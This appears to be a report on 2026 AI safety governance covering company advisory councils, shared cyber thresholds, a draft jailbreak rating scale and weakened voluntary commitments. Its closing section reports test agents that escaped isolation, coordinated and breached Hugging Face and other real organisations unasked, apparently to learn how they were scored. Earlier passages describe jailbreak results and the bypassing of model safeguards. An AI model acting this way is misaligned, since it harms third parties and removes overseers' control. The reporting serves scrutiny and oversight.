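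OpenAI promised that such advice would "directly inform our evaluations and safeguards". In this example, its staff could write pairs of requests, one from a defender and one from an attacker, and measure how often the model helps each. The advice could also shape the rules for trusted access, a programme to give vetted defenders more capable tools, which OpenAI announced in the same post. OpenAI planned to extend the council's work to other dangerous capabilities.

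### What became of the council

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "will be establishing" the council and would share more about it soon. Two searches on 4 December 2026 found no follow-up, list of members, terms of appointment or meeting schedule. They also found no system card (the safety report OpenAI publishes with a model) or release decision that credited the council's advice. The council may be working in private, or OpenAI may have dropped the idea or given the job to another programme.

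The section on outside experts in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, does not name the Frontier Risk Council, though it would have been a natural place to do so. OpenAI writes there that it "may" consult independent evaluators, people who test its safeguards, and other specialists.

The other document, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explains why the company concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and how it would release the model anyway. The release involved almost exactly the question OpenAI had set the council. The company expected Astra's safeguards to obstruct more legitimate security work than it ultimately wanted, and it planned to give a small group of testers the most advanced capabilities first. The document describes expert-led assessments and outside red teams but does not mention the council.

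These omissions are weak evidence, because OpenAI had no duty to list everyone it consulted. But if the council's members had endorsed the plan, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, because support from respected defenders would have made the Astra decision more convincing.

OpenAI has named other advisers. In 2024 its board's new safety committee was to consult Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, and John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Creates AI Safety Committee After Criticism*. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced an independent group on 21 September 2026 to guide how the company reviews and communicates mathematical results. In November OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to advise on national and cyber security. People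 who currently defend networks may have more reason than former officials to stay anonymous, since attackers could target them. That would justify withholding some names, but OpenAI could still confirm that the council exists.

### From advice to decision at OpenAI

Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks gives the council a fixed role in decisions about a model. The council's advice could reach the staff who write threat models and tests, or the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

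| Body | Who appoints it | What it may do about a release |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Council | OpenAI | Advise |
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Recommend |
| Chief executive, or a person he designates | The company's board | Decide |
| Safety and Security Committee | The board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation | Review the decision and demand information; the board may reverse it |

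Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group approves threat models, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. Any outside opinions it requests are only part of the evidence. OpenAI appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and the chair decides when the group cannot. The chief executive can decide without the group, because the framework explicitly denies the group the power to "filibuster".

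The board's committee has gained independence since its creation. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the four directors who led it, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI also gave the committee authority to delay a release.

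In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation under the Foundation's control. It promised California's attorney general that safety would come before financial considerations in decisions about safety and security. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and would have the right to observe all the company's board meetings and see the information it received about safety decisions. The other three committee members at the time also sat on the OpenAI board. Directors with both roles know the business well, but they may have to delay a product their company is counting on.

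In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. He also advises CAISI, the US government centre that tests frontier models, where he recuses himself from model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI.

If the council warned that a new model gave intruders too much help against water utilities, its advice could get lost at several points in this chain. Staff might decide they could not build a good test. If they did build one, the Safety Advisory Group might find the results unconvincing, or the chief executive might accept the risk. The committee could still step in, but only if somebody told it about the warning. Each decision might be reasonable, and the public would see only the final system card. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope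 of its tests and its reasons for a major release, with redactions where necessary, but it makes no such commitment about advice it rejects. Its employees can request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but the framework gives outside advisers no similar right.

This process was changing in late 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee still had their roles in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, though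 it said only that the group's review may happen. With the Preparedness team gone, it is less clear who would turn the council's advice into tests.

### The well-being council and adult mode

OpenAI has released much more information about another council, which advises it on how ChatGPT affects people's emotions and mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced the members on 14 October 2025, who included researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, Georgia Tech and Northwestern University. The members had met in person the week before and would hold recurring meetings with the teams they advised. OpenAI said it would remain responsible for its decisions.

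Some members had already influenced OpenAI's parental controls. The company consulted them individually on questions including which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and it says their feedback made the messages more caring. The effect is modest and only OpenAI has described it, but the description is specific enough for an outsider to compare with the finished product.

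Altman announced "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotic text, on X within hours of the council's introduction. The council's members later opposed the plan unanimously, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that they warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly get access. OpenAI's age detection system at one point mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so the same error rate across all of them would have let in about 12 million.

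OpenAI kept working on adult mode despite the warning, then postponed the launch indefinitely in early March 2026. It said adult mode was still coming but that it wanted to concentrate on other products first. The Decoder reports that internal concerns and technical problems also contributed. The council may have strengthened the internal opposition, but the other reasons could have caused the delay on their own.

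The council's members gave OpenAI frank advice even though it had chosen them, so a council picked by a company is not always compliant. But the public learned of their unanimous objection from a newspaper. Without that report, readers would know only about the council's help with parental controls, which reflected well on OpenAI.

### Anthropic's council and its trust

Anthropic announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in August 2025. Its members included the former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester and two former heads of the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. They know a great deal about the threats that frontier models might worsen. But Anthropic also asked the council to help find government uses for its models, in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. The council's role is therefore partly commercial, and the same members could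 be advising on both limiting a capability and selling it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, by contrast, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number it can elect rises over time to a majority of the board. In September 2023, Anthropic described the trust as a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors. Christiano was one of the first trustees until he left for the government in 2024. In May 2024 the trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later.

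| | Frontier Risk Council | Well-being council | Anthropic's national security council | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By OpenAI; no members announced | By OpenAI | By Anthropic | First trustees by Anthropic, later ones by the trustees |
| Pay | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | No financial stake in the company |
| Access before release | Not announced | Consulted on planned features | Not announced | Capability reports before some releases, under Anthropic's 2025 policy |
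| Power | Advice | Advice | Advice | Election and removal of directors |

Neither company has announced that any of these bodies has the right to publish. The Axon board had better terms for publishing than any of them, and it published detailed reports before most of its members resigned in 2022.

The trust has real power, but it is poorly suited to settling a dispute about a single model because it cannot veto a release. If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release something dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the new directors would then have to overrule management. The model could be released before this process finished. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust therefore works mainly by influencing who runs the company. Its closest counterpart at OpenAI is the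 Foundation, which controls the company and whose board includes the safety committee.

The trustees also need information to know when to use their power. Anthropic's 2025 policy required management to give the board and the trust the capability report, with any internal and outside feedback, before going ahead with a model that had needed a full assessment. A technical council could help the trustees interpret such a report. The two kinds of body would work better together, since specialists can recognise a danger and trustees can remove directors who ignore it, but neither company has announced a formal link between the two bodies.

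### The case for and against confidential advice

People speak more freely in private. A bank's head of security might tell OpenAI which attack her team would fail to notice, but she would not put that in a document attackers could read. OpenAI also has to be candid with its advisers, and it can show them an unfinished model or a safeguard that doesn't work only if it trusts them not to publish the details. While testing Astra, OpenAI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and was still reporting them to the software's maintainers when it announced the results, so an adviser who published them early would have helped attackers.

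Confidential advice can also be fast. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it published its conclusion 25 days later. A council that had to consult the public and agree on a written report would probably have been too late to inform that conclusion.

Classified knowledge is a limited reason to appoint former officials to a council, because a confidentiality agreement with a company does not entitle them to share secrets with its staff. They may know where real attackers have failed and can suggest that a company test one step more carefully, though perhaps without explaining why. For nuclear risks, OpenAI's framework relies on consulting the government because classified information is difficult to handle.

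The main problem with confidentiality is that outsiders cannot tell whether the company asked for advice, what advice it received, or whether it followed that advice. A company can announce a council, gain a reputation for caution, and never consult it. Secrecy can also hide poor advice. Cyber defenders on a council may work for firms that want early access to the most capable models, which gives them a reason to recommend generous access for defenders. They may sincerely believe in that recommendation, but the public cannot account for the conflict of interest without knowing who they are.

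When he joined OpenAI's safety committee, Christiano (2026) urged the world in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. By his standard, a company should get no credit for a council whose work outsiders cannot see, even if the council gives good advice.

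The arguments for secrecy apply to what advisers say about particular weaknesses, but not to the existence of a council, its members' conflicts of interest or how often it met. OpenAI has already worked out more open terms for another group of outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It also covers how to settle disputes, disclose conflicts of interest and publish findings after a period for responsible disclosure. Similar terms would suit a council, even though it gives opinions rather than carrying out assessments. OpenAI could publish a summary of the council's advice, and its own response, once the sensitive details were out of date. The main drawback would be having to explain in public why it had rejected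 some of the advice.

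## Shared cyber thresholds and a rating scale for jailbreaks, 2026

OpenAI wanted its Frontier Risk Council to help it decide where useful cybersecurity work ends and misuse begins. The Frontier Model Forum took up the same question for its six members. In February 2026, the Forum described the cyber thresholds its members shared, and in the autumn it proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks. Between February and the autumn, models passed some of the tests behind the thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that one of its own models had reached its highest cyber level.

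### The thresholds members share

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (13 February 2026) identifies two core thresholds in its members' frameworks. One concerns models that significantly help people with limited cybersecurity skills carry out sophisticated attacks. The other concerns AI systems that can carry out an entire attack without human help.

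Nearly every member also treats the discovery of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws a program's makers do not yet know about, as a major step. Updates protect a system against attackers who rely on known flaws, but not against an attacker who has found a new one.

The table summarises the members' thresholds as of January 2026. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a hardened target is a system that its owners have taken care to protect.

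| Company | What the model can do | Attacker's skill | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them | Moderate, such as undergraduate-level knowledge | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not specified | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not specified | Not specified |
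| Meta | Break into a whole corporate network automatically, exploit critical zero-days before defenders can fix them, or enable very damaging fraud | Not specified | Networks and software with best-practice protection, except for fraud |
| Microsoft, High | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Low to medium | Includes critical infrastructure |
| Microsoft, Critical | Help exploit major vulnerabilities, or enable new attack strategies | Low for the vulnerabilities, expert for the strategies | Hardened targets, for the strategies |
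| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Not specified | Reasonably hardened targets, for whole operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | Build working zero-day exploits of every severity without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Not specified | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets |

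The members agree more about automation than about novice attackers. Only Amazon and Microsoft specify how skilled the attacker is, and the attacker Amazon describes already has some training. The forum included only thresholds where it saw a consensus, so the comparison probably makes the members look more alike than they are.

Several thresholds depend on how well the target is protected, but the forum found little agreement on what counts as good security. One company might test its model on an office network with up-to-date software and two-step logins, while another might add a team that watches for intruders around the clock. The same model could cross the threshold in one test but not the other.

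### Attackers and the stages of an attack

The forum recommends that companies find the bottlenecks in a cyberattack by mapping its "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker must complete. Security specialists already have detailed versions of this sequence. Someone attacking a water utility, for example, might gather information about its staff and computers, use a software flaw to get in, and gain administrator privileges. The attacker could then move through the network to the machines that control the pumps and shut the pumps down.

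The hardest step depends on the attacker. A novice might get into the network but not know how to move through it without setting off an alarm. An experienced criminal group could complete every step but might have too few skilled people to attack more than a few utilities at a time. A model could therefore increase the danger by making novices more capable or by letting experts attack many more targets.

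Most of the members' thresholds concern attackers with little skill. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that frameworks generally neglect the highly skilled, well-funded groups that may be able to do the most harm. It suggests that such groups may gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms. This assumption was reasonable for models that mostly explained known techniques, but it is much weaker for a model that finds new vulnerabilities, since a state's hackers would know how to exploit them. OpenAI's thresholds avoid the problem because they apply regardless of the attacker's skill.

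The forum also leaves open how to count many small attacks. If a model helped 1,000 novices do $1 million of damage each, the total would be $1 billion. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies its $1 billion threshold to a single incident, so these attacks might not count.

### Why the line is harder to draw than in biology

Few people have a legitimate reason to make a dangerous virus, so a company can refuse to help with some biological tasks without hindering many legitimate users. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers often need the same help.

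The cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in 2026, show what this means in practice. In July Anthropic published a detailed list of the uses it intended to block:

- It blocks requests for help with ransomware or with sabotaging power and water systems, because this help is worth far more to attackers than to defenders.
- It also blocks exploit development and penetration testing, in which professionals try to break into a client's systems with permission. Anthropic accepts that this work is legitimate but cannot yet reliably limit it to people who have permission.
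- It generally allows searches for vulnerabilities that other models can already find, though it blocks many of these requests as a precaution.
- It allows defensive work such as fixing known flaws, installing updates and analysing malicious software.

Anthropic would prefer to allow many of the harmless requests it blocks. It chose a wide safety margin because a filter that allows every legitimate request will also allow more of the dangerous ones.

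Someone who uses a model for help with biology usually still has to do the laboratory work, whereas a model with access to a computer and hacking tools can carry out much of a cyberattack itself. Companies therefore cannot count on the user's lack of practical skill to prevent an attack. Cyber defences also change constantly as people discover new flaws and fix old ones, so a capability that looks alarming one year may be a routine part of defence the next.

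Cyber risk is easier to study than biological risk. Researchers can build a realistic network and let a model attack it without endangering anyone, and security companies publish data from thousands of real break-ins. Biologists cannot safely test most steps of an attack and have very few past cases to study. The main difficulty in cybersecurity is deciding who should have access to a capability that is useful to both attackers and defenders.

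### Weighing the benefit to defenders

The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to consider how a model would change the balance between attackers and defenders, but offers no way to calculate this. As with other risks, it wants people outside the companies to help decide which trade-offs are acceptable.

Here is an invented example of such a calculation. Suppose a new model can find 100 serious flaws in a program that hospitals use, and the developer gives defenders the model a month before anyone else. Programmers fix 80 of the flaws, and hospitals install the fixes on 70 percent of their machines. When attackers get the model, every machine still has the 20 unfixed flaws, and 30 percent of the machines have the other 80 as well. The average machine has 44 flaws that attackers can find, compared with 100 if everyone had received the model on the same day.

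The head start more than halves the exposure. But if attackers without the model would have found only five of the flaws, the release still leaves the hospitals much worse off. To avoid this, programmers and hospitals would have to fix nearly all the flaws on nearly all the machines within the month. The case for releasing such a model is stronger if attackers will soon have something similar anyway, because without the release, defenders would face the same flaws with no head start.

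Giving defenders early access also requires a way to identify them. The forum warns that people can fake credentials or change jobs, and that small organisations may lack the staff to pass a strict vetting process. A small hospital could therefore be among the last to benefit, although it may have the weakest defences.

### The tests and how quickly models passed them

The forum recommends that companies test a model before adding safeguards, to see the most it can do, and again with safeguards in place, close to release. It lists five abilities that suggest a model has reached a core threshold: planning an attack, finding a zero-day, writing complex malicious software, gaining more control inside a system, and attacking a hardened target on its own. The baseline for comparison is what people can do with other available tools.

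Companies can test for these abilities in several ways. Question sets test a model's knowledge, and capture-the-flag challenges test whether it can use that knowledge to solve a contained problem. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, test whether it can link many steps together. The forum also lists red teaming and uplift trials.

Each method can give misleading results. A model may score well on a published challenge because the solution was in its training data. Capture-the-flag challenges have a clear goal, which makes them easier than a real attack, and cyber ranges may have no defenders trying to stop the model. Companies also give their models different tools during testing, so their scores are hard to compare.

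The threshold for helping novices concerns what people can do with a model, but most published tests measure what a model can do alone. The forum's list of public cyber tests, which it does not claim is complete, includes only two documents that report an uplift trial, both from Meta in 2024. Companies therefore have much better evidence about automation than about how much models help unskilled attackers.

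Models passed some of the leading tests within months of the forum's report. Meserole told Congress on 4 June that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking challenges. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta had cited this benchmark in their safety reports. He also said that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex cyber range built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

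The cyber range is the more informative of these results because the model had to carry out a long attack, though not necessarily against anyone defending the network. A perfect score on CyBench mainly shows that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models. Companies used to cite failures on such tests as evidence that a model was below the threshold. For the strongest models, they now need harder tests or must assume that the model may have crossed the threshold.

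### High in February, Critical in September

OpenAI had been making that assumption about its High threshold since December 2025. In the post announcing the Frontier Risk Council, OpenAI described High as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Both of the Preparedness Framework's examples of High involve automation, so a model that helped a skilled intruder but could not work alone would fit the post's description more clearly than the framework's.

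On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the High label whether a model can do what the definition describes.

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, less than seven months after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A High model might carry out every step of a cyberattack on a company with ordinary protection, while a Critical model could find new ways into many of the systems that a country depends on.

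OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the finding. Safeguards make the public version refuse advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the model's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI judged that these safeguards met its framework's requirements for a Critical model.

### Did other members make the same decision?

Anthropic ended up with a similar arrangement, keeping the full cyber abilities of its Mythos models for selected users and offering the public Fable 5, a version with safeguards. But it started from a different kind of rule than OpenAI. Its 2025 policy, which the forum's comparison quotes, listed advanced cyber operations as a capability to investigate and attached no fixed safeguards to it.

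The forum's report probably did little to bring the two companies together. OpenAI had announced its plan for trusted access two months earlier. The US government also strongly influenced releases that summer. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* (2026), the government restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos after Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks. OpenAI then released its GPT-5.6 models in stages, apparently because of what had happened to Anthropic.

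Safeguards at some other companies were much weaker. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks against the safeguards of four models and reported the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, at a cost of less than $300, but none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreaks covered cyberattacks as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. xAI does not belong to the forum but Google does, so membership does not guarantee strong safeguards.

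The four models differ in ability, and a less capable model may need less protection, so these results do not prove that Google broke its own framework. FAR.AI's test also did not prove that the two stronger models were secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) reports that somebody found a jailbreak that worked on GPT-5.6 Sol across many kinds of harmful request, including help with cyberattacks.

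Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because jailbreaks differ in severity. A simple count of jailbreaks can indeed mislead, but companies had no common way to measure their severity.

### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

In autumn 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed the Jailbreak Rating Framework, a scale for rating jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. The forum intends the scale to work for models from any developer.

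An assessor scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria. Capability gain and capability scope measure its severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure the likelihood that someone will use it.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers get nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model can attack about as well as it could with no safeguards |
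| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to guide the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

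The severity and likelihood scores together produce a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and, according to Tom's Hardware, acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores.

A hypothetical example shows why the forum added this rule. Jailbreak A gets a model to help with several routine attacks that criminals can already buy as a service. It scores 0 for capability gain, but 3 for each of the other factors because it is broad, easy to use and public. Jailbreak B lets a model search one family of programs for new vulnerabilities as though it had no safeguards. It scores 3 for capability gain and 1 for scope. It also scores 1 for ease of use because it takes some skill, and 0 for ease of discovery because finding it took a specialist team months of expensive work.

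Simply adding the scores would give A a total of 9 and B a total of 5, although only B gives attackers something new. The ceiling keeps A at the bottom of the scale, however easy it is to use, and the developer can handle it under its normal policies. The floor stops B from getting a very low rating just because few people could find or use it. A rare and difficult jailbreak can still be a serious danger if a capable group obtains it.

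Anthropic had published a similar draft in July, after Fable 5 returned. In that version, a jailbreak with no capability gain also automatically gets the lowest rating. For all others, the four scores add up to a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware found the two documents "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the forum's.

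Anthropic's draft gives its top score for capability gain to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. A jailbreak that mainly helped novices could score lower, even though helping novices is one of the two core thresholds in the forum's February report. The companies could therefore add safeguards against misuse by novices and then treat the failure of those safeguards as minor.

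One problem with the forum's scale is that it uses two different baselines for capability gain. A score of 0 is relative to the tools available elsewhere, while a score of 3 is relative to what the same model can do without safeguards. Jailbreaks that removed all safeguards from a weak model and a much stronger one might therefore both score 3, even though the stronger model would be far more dangerous. Developers could address this by also publishing how capable each model is without its safeguards.

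Version 1.0 is a draft, and the forum has advised people not to rely on it yet. The forum will test the scale on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026, as Kumari reported in *Explained* (2026).

### A baseline that moves

The scale compares a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have, so the same jailbreak will get a lower rating as those tools improve. If, by 2028, free software could do everything that jailbreak B makes possible, the jailbreak's capability gain would fall from 3 to 0.

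Anthropic defends this approach with the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a very common piece of software. Before the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that let a model discover it would have been extremely serious. Today every security scanner can detect Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new. A developer that treated both cases as equally urgent would take time away from more dangerous jailbreaks and block defenders from doing routine checks.

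The same argument applies to the recent Fable 5 suspension. Techzine reports that less capable models, including the openly available Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found after Amazon got around its safeguards. On a scale with a moving baseline, that jailbreak would probably have been rated very low. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to propose such a scale, since a low official rating might have helped it keep its model on the market. The argument for the scale may still be right, but Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason for people outside the companies to check the baseline.

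A moving baseline can also make safety appear to improve when it has not. Suppose that in 2026 attackers succeed against a type of target 10 percent of the time with free tools and 30 percent with a jailbroken model. By 2028 the free tools have improved, and attackers succeed 30 percent of the time with either. The jailbreak's rating has fallen to zero, but attackers using free tools succeed three times as often as they did in 2026.

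Companies can raise the baseline themselves, because attackers can also use other companies' models with weaker safeguards, such as those that FAR.AI broke for under $300. If one developer releases a powerful model that is easy to jailbreak, a jailbreak of a competitor's model adds less to what attackers can already do, so its rating falls. Each company can then truthfully claim that fixing its own jailbreak would make little difference, even though together they have made attacks much easier. The forum warned about this risk creep in its work on thresholds.

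In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum left the choice of baseline open but suggested that companies might benefit from a common approach. The new scale provides one for jailbreaks, but it uses the moving baseline and does not remove the risk of drift.

One remedy would be for the forum to publish two ratings for each jailbreak, one comparing it with current tools and the other with the tools of a fixed year. CVSS already does something similar for software flaws. It gives each flaw a base score that does not change as attackers' tools improve, and lets organisations adjust for current threats separately. Developers would use the current rating to decide what to fix first, and everyone else could use the fixed one to see whether jailbreaks were becoming more dangerous.

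Outsiders would also need to know who assigned the scores. AI Frontiers criticises the present system because developers grade reports of jailbreaks in their own products, using criteria that the reporting researchers cannot see. A public scale would let a researcher challenge a score, for example by showing that a supposedly equivalent free tool does not work. But the forum has no power to settle such a dispute, or to make a member fix a jailbreak that everyone agrees is critical.

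## How far voluntary limits held in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum cannot enforce its members' safety policies, so those policies depend on each company's willingness to follow them even when doing so is against its interests. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that one of its promises was too strict to keep.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained one of the clearest if-then rules in the industry. They matched each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep the risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put those safeguards in place. Version 3.0, published on 24 February, dropped this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would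 no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The new policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from the stricter steps it thinks the whole industry should take. It does not promise that Anthropic will take the stricter steps if its rivals don't. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because it is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of its quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those results do not prove that the risk is high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

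Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, it doubted that any company could meet the policy's highest requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

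These reasons explain why Anthropic could not promise the safeguards. They are a weaker argument for dropping the pause, which was meant for cases where a company could not build the safeguards in time. A company can stop training a model without outside help, even though it needs help to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service. The best argument against pausing is that a less careful rival would take the lead and the world would be no safer.

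Another weakness of the new condition is that only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others. If every member of the forum adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would have to pause at any given time, and in a close race none would.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had basically given up on hard barriers to a release and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee's personal defence of the change, replied that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It conceded that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One commenter on the post wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.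 Both accounts can be true. Anthropic kept to the letter of its policy, but people who relied on what its staff told them have good reason to trust its next commitment less.

Anthropic did add some ways for outsiders to check its work. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In some circumstances, it would also give outside reviewers a nearly complete version and let them criticise it publicly. As of February, none of its models required such a review.

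No forum rule prevented Anthropic's change, and version 3.0 still meets the forum's membership conditions on published guidelines and release reviews. The Seoul commitments of 2024 came closer to prohibiting the change. Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks, and that promise makes no exception for a company without a lead. But Anthropic could technically keep the promise by deciding that a risk is tolerable when a competitor would create it anyway.

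The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, found that three other forum members, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had also weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The forum's suggested remedy for such erosion is safeguards at least as strict as the current norm, but this offers little protection when four of its six members relax their policies, because the norm becomes less strict too.

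### When agents broke out of their tests

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them.

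METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and published its findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack, which nobody had asked them to do. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

Other members had similar failures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, with the earliest breach in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The public learned of that breach at least three months after it happened. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches that happened during tests.

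The longest known delay in telling a government was 84 days, in Australia. OpenAI gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. How much of the delay was OpenAI's fault depends on whether it discovered the access late, because of poor monitoring, or discovered it early and chose to wait.

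OpenAI had few written rules of its own for this situation. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies in the spring, OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The other members that the institute examined had made different promises:

- Anthropic had a written procedure for identifying serious incidents, assembling a response team and reporting to the authorities within legal deadlines.
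- Google DeepMind aimed to inform governments if a model reached one of its capability thresholds and posed a material risk to public safety that the company had not mitigated.
- Meta said that it would update its published safety report on a model that was involved in a major incident.

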